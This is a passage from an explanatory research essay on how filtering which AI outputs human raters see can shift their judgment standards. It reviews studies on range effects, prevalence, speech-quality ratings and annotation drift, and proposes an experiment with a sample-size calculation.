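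In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. When that probability was 0.5, the AI's guess was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they had followed the AI. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves, and much less to distrust of the AI.

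These results suggested that the AI should label the statements it was confident about and send people the rest, along with its probability for each. In the second stage, 2,000 people tried this and several other policies, with eight statements under each. The accuracy figures include the statements the AI labelled.

| Who judges what | Do people see the AI's probability? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
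| AI judges everything | – | 73.3% |
| People judge everything | No | 68.9% |
| People judge everything | Yes | 72.3% |
| People judge only uncertain statements | Yes | 74.9% |
| People judge only uncertain statements | No | 74.7% |

Sending people only the uncertain statements worked best, and showing them the AI's probability made no clear difference. This supports the usual case for triage filters, at least when the aim is to get as many right answers as possible.

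The experiment also allows a rough check for context effects. People who judged every statement without help were 64% accurate on those with an AI probability between about 0.40 and 0.68. When the filter removed all other statements, accuracy on this band was close to the 64% that the researchers had predicted. So people did about equally well on uncertain statements whether or not they also saw the clearer ones. Unaided accuracy was higher on the full set, at 68.9%, because that set also included easier statements.

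This is reassuring, but it was an easy test. Eight statements per policy gave people little time to get used to a new mix, whereas the contractor works with hers for months. Participants learned the right answer after every statement, which would have helped correct any drift. They also knew how common true statements were, because the screen showed that each statement had a 57% chance of being true in the filtered set and 65% in the full set. And as the hospital study showed, the kinds of errors people make can change even when their accuracy stays similar.

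A filter that removes cases from only one side changes the mix much more. Agarwal and colleagues consider a policy in which the AI labels every statement with a probability above 0.58 as true, and people judge the rest without seeing the AI's probabilities. People would get 61.2% of the remaining statements right if they judged them as unaided people did in the full set. The researchers predict 65.3% if people know how common true statements are in the remaining set, because they would then lean less towards "true". The researchers did not test this policy.

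In this case a stricter criterion for "true" is useful, because fewer of the remaining statements are true. A reviewer with a fixed definition of "harmful" can also use the prevalence of harmful answers when she is unsure of the facts, such as whether a drug dose is safe. But prevalence should not affect how rude an answer has to be before she calls it disrespectful, or how large the gap between two answers has to be before she calls one "much better". A developer who tells her the mix of cases may therefore improve her factual judgments without making her other standards steadier.

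As AI improves, fewer cases need to go to people. For GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best policy would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Involving people would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over letting the AI judge everything, down from 2.3. This estimate assumes that people would still respond to a given probability as they did in 2024, even though they would see a much smaller and less typical selection of statements.

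## What should change when a judge sees only close pairs?

Most people in the experiments so far judged one thing at a time, such as a dot, a bag or a statement. The contractor mostly compares two answers, which may protect her from much of the distortion. If seeing only close pairs makes her harder to please, that presumably affects her view of both answers equally, so she still prefers the same one.

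### Why a shared shift cancels

Suppose the two answers leave her with impressions of quality uA and uB, and that in context k she turns an impression u into a rating Jk(u). The function Jk can be curved, and it can differ between queues. It only has to be strictly increasing, so that a better impression always gets a higher rating. Then:

if uA > uB, then Jk(uA) > Jk(uB) for every k

Parducci's formula normally gives a function like this, because a larger item sits higher in the range and never ranks lower. Suppose a queue has one answer at each whole-number quality from 0 to 10. With range and rank weighted equally, the answers with qualities of 5 and 6 have J values of 0.50 and 0.60. If a cleaning program deletes every answer below 4, those values drop to 0.17 and 0.33. The judge still prefers the second answer, but if she accepts only answers with a J above 0.4, she now rejects both answers,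 which she would have accepted before the deletion.

So the argument applies to her picks, but not to her decisions about whether an answer is acceptable or to absolute ratings, such as a score from 1 to 5. A developer who infers her preference from separate scores for the two answers is only partly protected. A shift can't reverse their order, but it can leave both answers with the same score, so the preference is lost.

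The filter doesn't change which answer is ahead, but it can change a strength rating, because the judge rates the size of each gap against the other gaps in her queue. That is why the gap of 3 in the earlier example went from "slightly better" to "much better". Ties can change for the same reason, since a tie is the label she gives to the smallest gaps. In that example, a gap of 1 has a J of 0.10 before the filter and 0.22 after it. If she calls everything below 0.15 a tie, the same pair changes from a tie to "slightly better".

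*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) gives some idea of how much personal standards affect ratings, picks and ties. Experts judged aesthetic quality both by rating single items and by comparing pairs. One expert's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The rankings from the comparisons agreed more closely, but the use of ties varied. Some experts never used them, and one used them for 25.7% of pairs. These differences are between people rather than contexts, but they suggest that ties depend on a personal threshold even when experts largely agree on their picks.

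The cancellation also works for groups of items if the judge sees them mixed together. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing habits in research papers, had two annotators label items as annoying or not. One annotator labelled 5.6% of the items from recent papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The items came in random order, so such a drift should raise the rate for every group of papers alike, and the study treats comparisons between groups as safer than the rates themselves. If the annotator had labelled all the old papers first and the new ones afterwards, the drift would have looked like a change in how people write.

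### Comparing like with like

The algebra assumes that context changes the rating but not the impression. Mellers and Birnbaum tested this with their dot patterns. When students rated single patterns on a sheet of mostly light ones, their ratings of 12 and 18 dots were further apart than their ratings of 60 and 90 dots. On mostly dark sheets, the ratings of 60 and 90 dots were further apart. If the sheet had changed how dark the patterns looked, students who compared two patterns directly should have shown the same reversal.

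Eighty other students made these comparisons. Each worked through 121 pairs and judged either the difference in darkness, on a scale from −90 to 90, or the ratio. The judged differences came out in much the same order on both kinds of sheet, with no reversal. Mellers and Birnbaum's estimates of how dark each pattern seemed were also nearly identical for the two sheets.

This is good evidence that context doesn't change the order of the gaps, but weaker evidence about their labels. According to a footnote, the experiment varied the spacing of the patterns but did not systematically vary the spread of the gaps between them. Mellers and Birnbaum expected the label for a gap to depend on the other gaps a judge sees, and a close-pair filter changes which gaps those are.

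In their third experiment, the context did change the estimated impressions. They asked 157 students to compare the darkness of a dot pattern with the size of a circle. Everyone saw the same six circles, but the dot patterns came from one of four sets. A pattern of 27 dots seemed darker when most of the other patterns were light, and the difference between 12 and 90 dots seemed larger when the set had a narrow range. Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that students first placed each pattern among the patterns and each circle among the circles, and then compared the two positions. Similarly, Mellers found in 1982 that people called a professor's salary fair when its place among the salaries matched the professor's place in the merit ranking.

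So comparisons within one dimension seem less affected by context than comparisons across two. I'd put limited weight on the contrast, because people don't normally have to decide whether a patch is darker than a circle is large, and students with no other basis for an answer may have fallen back on relative position. Context can also affect comparisons within one dimension. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* cites later experiments on similarity and attractiveness in which the spacing of the items changed the order of people's ratings, which a change in labelling alone can't do.

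When two answers differ only in whether the drug dose is right, the contractor is comparing like with like. Often, though, she has to weigh one answer's lead in accuracy against the other's lead in style. The experiment with imaginary classmates is only partly reassuring, because its two exams had the same distribution of scores. Mellers and Birnbaum warned that if the distributions were very different, the exams might behave like separate dimensions, and accuracy and style probably do have different distributions.

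### How a choice can flip

Mellers and Cooke reported in 1994 that trade-offs depend on the range of each attribute. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* describes an experiment on this effect, in which people rated apartments by rent and commute. Some saw commutes of 10 to 26 minutes and others saw commutes of 1 to 50 minutes. The difference between 10 and 26 minutes affected ratings less in the second group, where it covered about a third of the range, than in the first, where it covered the whole range.

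In *The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement*, Mellers and Cooke had people either rate apartments or choose between them. In one context, rents varied little and distances to campus varied widely, and in the other the reverse was true. People reversed their preference between the same two apartments when the context changed. The most expensive apartment, also the closest to campus, ranged from the 28th to the 80th percentile of the 25 shared apartments, depending on the context and on whether people rated or chose.

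The contractor's picks could flip in the same way. Suppose answer A leads by 2 points on accuracy, answer B leads by 1.5 points on style, and she weighs each lead by its share of the range she has seen.

| Accuracy range | Style range | A's lead counts as | B's lead counts as | Her pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | B |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | B |

When a filter cuts the accuracy range from 10 to 4, she switches from B to A, though neither answer has changed. The switch happens once the range falls below about 6.7. In the last row, the filter shrinks both ranges by the same proportion, and she picks B again. The filter affects her choice by narrowing one attribute's range more than the other's.

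The algebra for shared shifts doesn't rule this out, because the context now acts on each attribute separately rather than on the whole answer. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) draw the same distinction in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*. If the brain scaled each option's value by the combined value of all the options, every value would shrink but the ranking would stay the same. They propose that it instead scales each attribute separately, which can change the ranking.

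A cleaning program may be more likely than a close-pair filter to cause flips. The close-pair filter compares the answers within a pair, so it can keep a pair of terrible answers as well as a pair of excellent ones, and the contractor may still see the full range of accuracy. A pair can also be close overall because one answer's big lead in accuracy offsets the other's big lead in style. A cleaning program removes the blatantly harmful end of the safety range and leaves the other attributes nearly unchanged. If contractors judge a difference by its share of the range they see, small differences in safety would then weigh more heavily against differences in helpfulness.

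### Does a narrow range really make an attribute count for more?

The economics paper *A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2019) generalizes the idea. In its model, an attribute gets less weight as its range widens, but a difference spanning a wide range still counts for at least as much as one spanning a narrow range. The share-of-range rule in the table is the limiting case. Under a milder rule, with weight inversely proportional to the square root of the range, the pick still changes from B (0.67 against 0.63) to A (1.00 against 0.67). If range matters much less than that, A wins in both queues.

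Bushong and colleagues also tested the idea. They asked people to imagine having spent 30 minutes in a store buying a $500 phone, and asked whether they would fill in a 15-minute survey to save $5. One group imagined that they had expected a price of $490 to $510 and a visit of 5 to 55 minutes. The other group imagined that they had expected $190 to $810 and 15 to 45 minutes. The first group was more willing to do the survey, as the model predicts. In a laboratory study, *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) found that people bought more when price increases widened the range of prices on offer. Somerville estimated that the average participant would pay about 17% more.

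The rival focusing model of Kőszegi and Szeidl predicts the opposite, that an attribute counts for more when the options differ widely on it, because people pay more attention to it. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, suspected that each theory holds in different conditions. (Tommaso Bondi, an economist, is not the Bondi of the wildlife study.) They asked 1,603 people to rank four work contracts. Two contracts stayed the same throughout, one paying £2.20 for 9 counting tasks and the other £2.70 for 12. The other two widened the range of either pay or work. The table gives the share who preferred the £2.20 contract, and includes a follow-up that offered a bonus for deciding within 30 seconds.

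| Version | Wide range of work | Wide range of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and one kind of task | 48.1% | 47.3% |
| Pay and three kinds of task | 43.4% | 30.5% |
| Pay and one kind of task, under time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% |

If a wide range made an attribute count for less, people should have chosen the £2.20 contract more often when pay varied widely. In the simplest version, their choices didn't shift, although Bushong and colleagues had found a shift of about 10 points in the predicted direction with a similar design. With more attributes or less time, people chose the £2.20 contract clearly less often, so pay counted for more.

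AI answers differ in many ways at once, and contractors often work under time pressure, so the focusing result may be more relevant. It would reverse the direction of the flip. Suppose each lead counts in proportion to the range on that attribute instead of inversely. A's lead on accuracy then counts as 2 × 10 = 20, against 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 for B's lead on style, so A wins. If the accuracy range shrinks to 4, A's lead counts as 8 and A barely wins, but if it shrinks to 3, A's lead counts as 6 and B wins.

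It's unclear whether either result applies to the contractor, because people in the contract experiment saw all four options at once and she sees only two answers. A given pair is the same with or without the filter, so the filter can change her pick only if earlier pairs affect the range she uses to judge it. The apartment and phone experiments suggest that earlier options sometimes do affect people's judgments this way.

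Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, is more skeptical of the whole effect. In 1991, Baron and Beattie mostly found that trade-offs did not depend on range, except for attributes such as exam grades, where a number means little until one knows how everyone else did. Baron also points out that in Mellers and Cooke's work the highest value rose whenever the range did, so people may have reacted to large numbers rather than wide ranges. In a new experiment, 53 people valued an hour of travel at roughly twice as much money when shopping for a television as when shopping for a CD player at a third of the price, but the effects of range alone were inconsistent.

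If Baron is right about the exceptions, the contractor's judgments should be steadiest on attributes whose importance she understands independently of the queue. She knows, for example, what a tenfold overdose does to a patient. It is harder to say how much a slightly stiff tone should matter, so the other answers she has read may well determine how much weight she gives it. The flip is possible, but nobody can say with confidence which way it would go in this kind of work.

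### Close pairs and rare targets

A queue of close pairs differs from the low-prevalence experiments, although clear winners are rare in the queue just as weapons are rare in those experiments. People in the experiments sort items into a category, which requires a criterion, whereas a judge can pick the better of two answers without one.

Suppose that each pair contains one harmful and one harmless output, that d′ is 2, and that the judge picks whichever seems more harmful. Signal detection theory predicts that she is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), or about 92%, regardless of her criterion or the prevalence of harmful outputs. By contrast, in the earlier table, a judge with the same d′ who sorted single outputs missed 83% of the harmful ones at a prevalence of 2%.

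If the developer shows the two answers in random order, the left one is better about half the time, both before and after the filter, so the judge has no reason to start favoring one side. Her accuracy drops under a close-pair filter, but this is a selection effect, since the pairs that remain are harder to judge.

Strength ratings require judges to sort pairs into categories such as "much better," and the filter makes the clearest examples of that category rare. The findings on prevalence therefore apply, at least by analogy, but they conflict on the direction of the effect.

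### What each filter should do

The table lists the filters from the invented example, with picks and strength labels shown separately because the predictions for them differ. "With feedback" means judges learn after every item whether they were right, so reviewers who get feedback only on gold items fall between the two columns.

| Filter and task | Change in the mix | Shift with feedback | Shift without feedback | Confidence |
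|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pairs: pick the better output | Gaps shrink, but each side still wins about half the time | None | None, unless one attribute's range shrinks more than another's | Fairly high if the outputs differ in one respect, low for trade-offs |
| Close pairs: say how much better | Large gaps disappear | Perhaps fewer "much better" labels for the same gap | "Much better" for smaller gaps, and fewer ties for the same pair | Low with feedback, moderate without |
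| Flagged outputs: harmful or not | Harm rises from 2% to 20%, and most clearly harmless outputs go | More outputs marked harmful | Fewer borderline outputs marked harmful | Fairly high with feedback, low without |
| Cleaned outputs: harmful or not | Harm falls from 2% to 0.5%, and blatant cases go | Fewer outputs marked harmful, so more misses | More borderline outputs marked harmful | Fairly high with feedback, low to moderate without |

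These predictions are only about the direction of the shift, and they all extrapolate from other kinds of judging. The predictions for harm with feedback have the most evidence, since people who get feedback on every item have reliably become stricter about rare targets. The size of the shift is harder to predict because most of the experiments compared rare targets with targets that appeared about half the time, whereas flagging raises prevalence only from 2% to 20%.

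The predictions for harm judgments without feedback are weaker because two accounts conflict. When the clearly harmless outputs are removed and only flagged ones remain, range and rank both make a borderline output look milder. Levari's students likewise narrowed their idea of blue when blue dots became common. But a reviewer who realizes that her queue is all suspicious outputs might mark them more readily, as the radiologists apparently did with the half-cancer list. The accounts also conflict for cleaned outputs, with each prediction reversed. Which account holds may depend on how clearly the category is defined, as with blast cells and blue dots.

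For strength labels without feedback, range-frequency theory and concept change both imply that "much better" should stretch to cover smaller gaps, so that cell gets more confidence. The prediction with feedback is a guess based on an analogy with rare targets. It is also unclear what the feedback would be, since a developer rarely has a correct answer for how much better one output is than another.

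### What else would look like drift

Suppose that after the filtering starts, the contractor agrees less often with her colleagues and contradicts some of her own earlier labels. There are more ordinary explanations for this, but her manager might conclude that her standards have drifted.

One change is that the pairs are harder to judge. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured how often a single rater matched the winner chosen by a panel of 8 to 10. For the fifth of text prompts where the panel's margin was smallest, the rater matched it 49% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 78% where the margin was largest. Part of this difference follows from how the prompts were grouped, since a small margin means the panel was split.

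*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts did not agree very well when they compared six AI systems, several of them similar in quality. Agreement was substantially higher when the analysis included only three systems, one strong, one middling and one weak.

Guessing would make her inconsistent with herself. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called one "much better" (74%), but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%). With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction. A queue of slight preferences should therefore produce more reversals even if the contractor's standard doesn't change.

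Guessing doesn't push labels in any particular direction, however, which helps distinguish it from a shift in standards. In the study of research papers, each annotator also relabelled 80 items without knowing they were repeats. One kept 61 labels, and the changes included three into "annoying" and four out of it, which looks like noise. If the filter has changed how the contractor uses "much better", most of her changes on repeated pairs should go the same way.

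Fatigue is harder to separate from a shifted standard, because it would also change how she judges the same pair. Easy pairs may give her a rest, so a queue without them could tire her sooner. But fatigue should build up over a session and ease overnight, while a shifted standard can last. Wolfe's carry-over between blocks of skin lesions persisted across gaps of more than a day. Fatigue also doesn't explain well why the annotator's rate of "annoying" rose, since the rate was flat within each batch and jumped between batches labelled on different days.

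Reading behavior might help too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses at least twice, while those who agreed were more likely to re-read. If the contractor goes back and forth more after the filter, the pairs are probably harder for her. If she re-reads less and less as the day goes on, I'd suspect she is tired.

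The last explanation is that she relies more on superficial cues such as length. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people compare outputs of known quality, then regenerated the weaker output in 300 pairs to reverse which output was longer. Length was associated with about 66% of people's above-chance preference for the better output. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it. A share that large implies that the weaker output won more than half the time when it was longer. Longer answers can contain more useful information, so preferring them isn't necessarily a bias.

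When a judge sees only close pairs, length can decide more of her picks even though it matters no more to her than before. Suppose that being longer adds 0.5 to an answer's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. She picks the longer answer 8% of the time if it is 3 points worse apart from length, but 57% of the time if it is only 0.2 points worse. A manager who looked at her picks after the filter would see her choose the longer, slightly worse answer more often than not, and could easily mistake this for a new habit.

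## What has been observed in people who rate AI outputs?

The closest test of the contractor's situation comes from research on synthetic speech. Speech researchers usually ask people to rate short recordings from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), then average the ratings. Listeners tend to use the whole scale, however good or bad the recordings are. This tendency, called range-equalizing bias, closely resembles the range part of range-frequency theory. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) measured it by repeatedly removing the worse half of the speech systems.

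### Only the best voices

Researchers began with an earlier test in which 304 people rated recordings from 187 "systems", mostly speech programs but also some human speakers. They ranked the systems by score and made four smaller sets from the top 93, 46, 23 and 11. They then recruited 200 new listeners, each of whom took part in only one of the new tests, and played them recordings of that set's systems from the original collection. Each listener heard between 176 and 187 recordings, so the workload stayed about the same while the mix of systems changed.

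The last two columns cover only the 11 best systems, which appeared in every test. They form 55 possible pairs.

| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest fall in a system's score | Rank correlation with the original test | Pairs with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | – | – | 2 |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 11 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 17 |
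| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 25 |

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any recording from the top 11 systems. Listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s, and the lowest-ranked of the 11 scored 1.28 points less than before, almost a third of the distance from 1 to 5. The best systems' scores hardly changed. Listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, since they still chose high ratings more often than low ones.

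Cooper and Yamagishi did not repeat the 187-system test with new listeners, so differences between the old and new listeners may explain some of each fall in score. Comparing two of the new tests avoids this problem. The system whose score fell furthest lost 0.89 points when it was among 23 systems and 1.28 when it was among the top 11, so its score fell another 0.39 points when the bottom 12 were removed. That figure is uncertain because it comes from the most extreme system and only 24 people took the 11-system test.

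Much of the original ranking of these 11 systems was probably noise, since the original test found significant differences in just two of the 55 pairs. Both pairs kept their order. The ranking in the narrowest test had a correlation of only 0.31 with the original, but that doesn't show that the mix reversed anyone's preferences.

The growing number of significant differences fits the idea that people distinguish close items better in a narrow set. More ratings can't be the whole explanation, because the 93-system test found 11 differences even though each system had fewer than half as many ratings as in the original test. But the analysis probably exaggerates the improvement. Each listener rated a system once in the original test and 16 times in the narrowest one, and the statistical test treats those ratings as independent. Cooper and Yamagishi also corrected for multiple comparisons. If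 they did so separately for each test, a difference needed much stronger evidence to count as significant among 187 systems than among 11.

A narrower mix can also arise without a filter, because AI improves. Cooper and Yamagishi note that published scores for one speech program, Tacotron 2, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests used different listeners and sentences, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the program may have scored lower because listeners heard it alongside better ones. In another study they cite, three older systems scored a full point lower when listeners rated them alongside four modern ones. The three kept their order, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

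### Changing the reference point

In *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025), online listeners rated four high-quality speech codecs (programs that compress speech) on a 100-point scale. For comparison, they could hear a clean recording and a deliberately poor one, called an anchor. When Lechler and Balić replaced only the anchor, using a better one, the codecs' scores fell and the differences between three of them became more pronounced.

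Changing the anchor also reversed the order of two codecs when listeners rated one codec at a time. Stablecodec scored above a codec called ESC with the better anchor but below it with the worse one, and a repeat of the test confirmed the result with the worse anchor. The order did not change when listeners rated all four codecs together.

A shared shift in ratings can't explain this reversal. Lechler and Balić suspect that the particular distortions in the worse anchor caused it, but they could not fully explain the result. If something similar happens with text, the reference example could change which answer scores higher when a developer scores them separately, but it would have less effect on a contractor who sees both answers together.

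*Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024) argues, without measuring it, that preference tests avoid range-equalizing bias altogether, because each sample serves as the reference for the other. This agrees with the algebra for picks. Cooper and Yamagishi left pairwise comparisons of their top systems for future work.

### Predicting the narrower ratings

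In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked seven teams to predict the new speech ratings with programs developed on the original ratings of 187 systems. The organizers' baseline program had a rank correlation with listeners' scores of 0.75 for the top 46 systems and 0.61 for the top 23. The best team's program reached 0.94 and 0.95. Most programs did worse on the top 23, largely as expected from selecting the top systems, because systems closer in quality are harder to rank.

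The baseline's errors in predicting the scores themselves are more suggestive. Its predictions for the top 46 systems were typically off by a full point, as might happen if the new listeners used the scale differently. But here too, both the context and the listeners had changed.

*Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025) concludes from the same results that ranking high-quality speech systems is difficult. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (2026) included ratings that compare recordings, but none of its three tracks repeated the experiment with narrower sets.

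### Does the same happen with text?

No published experiment seems to have had people compare AI-generated texts or images in different mixes of pairs, with some pairs common to every mix. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators may construct preferences on the spot when a task is ambiguous, and that reward models should not learn from variation caused by wording or presentation order. It relies on general research into decision-making rather than a test of annotators.

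*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), the closest experiment with text, asked professional translators to score English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100. Nine came from AI systems and one from a person. Each screen showed one to four translations of the same text in random combinations, so a given translation appeared beside stronger ones on some screens and weaker ones on others.

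Stronger neighbouring translations lowered a translation's score by about 0.5 points on average. The estimated drop ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points across the six versions of the analysis. For comparison, when translators scored the same translation twice, their two scores differed by 8 to 14 points on average.

The effect may be small partly because the instructions described each part of the scale. A score of 85 or more, for example, meant that the translation needed little or no proofreading. Translators also marked individual errors before they gave a score. But the experiment changed only which translations appeared together on a screen. Each translator saw all the translations of a document over successive screens and could go back to revise earlier scores, so nobody worked for long with only strong translations. The contractor's filter could have a larger effect because she never sees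 the easy pairs.

Some translation studies found effects in the opposite direction. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations lower after a poor translation than after a good one. Among the more reliable workers, the influence of the previous score shrank by about two thirds over 100 sentences, perhaps because they became familiar with the scale. But in two tasks with only two possible answers, workers tended to switch answers from one item to the next, so the direction of the effect may depend on the task.

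Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, likewise found that people gave identical sentences slightly lower scores after reading degraded sentences earlier in the same document. Some of this drop may be reasonable, because a sentence can fit poorly with a bad translation of the text around it, but that reason doesn't apply to answers to unrelated prompts.

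To isolate the effect of order, *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) had 240 workers score the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two worst items got lower scores when they came later, and the best item got somewhat higher scores. Workers may have avoided extreme scores at first in case something better or worse was coming. Even the first item's score depended on its quality, so workers evidently started with standards of their own.

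### Drift during labelling

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels from 908 people who each judged whether 50 tweets were hateful or offensive, a task similar to checking AI outputs for harm. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hateful and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive.

Beck and colleagues suggest that people became tired or bored. This can't be tested with their data, because everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order. Only 60 different tweets appeared at each position, so the later ones may by chance have been slightly milder. The published margins of error are too small, because they are about what 44,550 independent labels would give, and many people labelled the same tweets. The order was random, so unlike a filter, the experiment didn't make hateful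 tweets rarer as people worked.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators rated how subjective 1,000 texts were on a scale from 0 to 100. In an interview, one annotator suspected that after several subjective texts in a row, they had started to look for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. Several theories predict this kind of contrast, but the evidence here is one person's impression.

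The same project also included something like a filter. Four months after the first ratings, two annotators re-rated 250 of the texts, of which the researchers had chosen 220 because the original ratings conflicted strongly and 30 because people had agreed better on them. The two annotators now agreed with each other much more than before, with a correlation of 0.68. This increase is hard to interpret. The new mix of texts may have changed their judgments, but texts chosen for unusually large disagreements also tend to show smaller ones the second time, regardless of which other texts are rated with them. A group that rated the same texts within the full set would have helped to separate these two explanations.

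In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine software practitioners graded the outputs of a language model that extracted names from tweets, and some changed their standards as they graded. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After they saw how often outputs did this, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Others thought of new criteria when they saw new kinds of error. Shankar and colleagues call these changes "criteria drift".

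Criteria drift can be an improvement, because people may discover what they want only by looking at outputs. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." But if a filter removes every example of some error, reviewers may never think of a rule against it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a different selection of outputs would have led to different criteria. The study also suggests that consistent labels can hide a change of mind, since one participant twice marked an output as bad just to match earlier grades.

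### How often do people contradict themselves anyway?

A manager who looks for drift also needs to know how often people change their labels when nothing else has changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated comparisons preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be about 57% to 79%.

Suppose a person has a fixed favorite in each pair but picks it only 80% of the time. Her picks in two sessions will match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, so a 68% match rate doesn't require her preferences to have changed between sessions.

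The "slightly better" choices were less consistent, so the team built and tested its reward model with only the "much better" pairs, which left 291 of 821 judgments. A filter that selects close pairs would presumably collect many judgments of the kind the team left out. Reversals might be even more common in the contractor's queue, because a language model had chosen the team's pairs for having substantially different responses.

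Harm labels are not much more consistent over time. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked 22 people to label texts as hateful or not, then label them again two to eight weeks later. Participants repeated their original label 74.5% of the time on average, but individual rates ranged from 20% to 92%. Half the texts were in a different language the second time, but this did not make people less consistent.

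So if the contractor changes a quarter or a third of her labels after the filter starts, that alone isn't evidence of a context effect. The manager would need to know how much similar contractors changed their labels without the filter, and in which direction.

### A direct test

A developer could run such a test on its own labelling platform. Contractors would first judge pairs from the full mix. The developer would then randomly assign half the contractors to stay with that mix and the other half to see only close pairs. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would learn after every ordinary pair how a panel of experts had judged it, and the rest would get no feedback.

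All four groups would also judge the same anchor pairs, which are fixed comparisons that make it possible to measure changes in judgment. (These are different from the poor recordings in audio tests.) The anchor pairs would need several properties:

- They should all be close pairs. A lopsided anchor pair would bring back the wide range that the filter is supposed to remove.
- They should look like ordinary work. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), some listeners rated the same audio much lower when it served as an anchor, apparently because their training had mentioned anchors.
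- They should never come with feedback, since people could learn the answers.
- Their order should differ from person to person, as Mathur and colleagues recommend, so that order effects average out.

Some anchor pairs should follow the same ordinary close pair in every group. If the groups still differ on those anchor pairs, the cause can't simply be contrast with the previous pair. The developer could also place some anchor pairs at the start of the next day, when fatigue should have eased.

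The main outcome would be how often people call the preferred answer in an anchor pair "much better". The developer should also record ties and which answer people pick, because a shared shift in standards should change the labels but not the picks.

### How many judgments would it take?

Suppose that people without the filter call the preferred answer "much better" in 30% of anchor pairs, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 40%. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of independent judgments each group needs is approximately:

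n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.3 and p₂ is 0.4. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the standard bell curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24)/0.01, or about 350 judgments per group. To detect a rise to only 35%, each group would need nearly 1,400.

These judgments are independent only if each comes from a different person. Someone who uses "much better" freely on one pair will probably do so on others, so her second judgment adds less information than a new person's first. If each person gives m judgments and the correlation between two judgments by the same person is ρ, the developer has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ at 0.1, an assumed value, the requirements are:

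| Anchor judgments per person | People per group | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 354 | 354 |
| 10 | 68 | 680 |
| 20 | 52 | 1,040 |
| 50 | 42 | 2,100 |

If the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1, the developer needs at least 36 people per group, however many judgments each person gives. The correlation may well be higher, because people differ in how they use strength labels and ties. If it is 0.3 and each person gives 20 judgments, each group would need 119 people.

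Measuring everyone before the filter starts would help a great deal, because the developer could then compare how much each person changed, and lasting differences between people would cancel out. With ρ at 0.3 and 20 anchor judgments both before and after, about 25 people per group would be enough. This assumes that the filter shifts everyone equally and that people's standards wouldn't change without it, so a careful developer would recruit more.

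Testing whether feedback changes the filter's effect by 10 percentage points would take four groups, each about twice as large as the groups in a simple two-group comparison. If feedback reversed the effect, from a rise of 10 points to a fall of 10, the difference would be 20 points, and each group could be about half as large as in the two-group comparison. The developer should also use many different anchor pairs, because a result based on a handful might not hold for other prompts.

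## Does the shift reach the trained model, and what reduces it?

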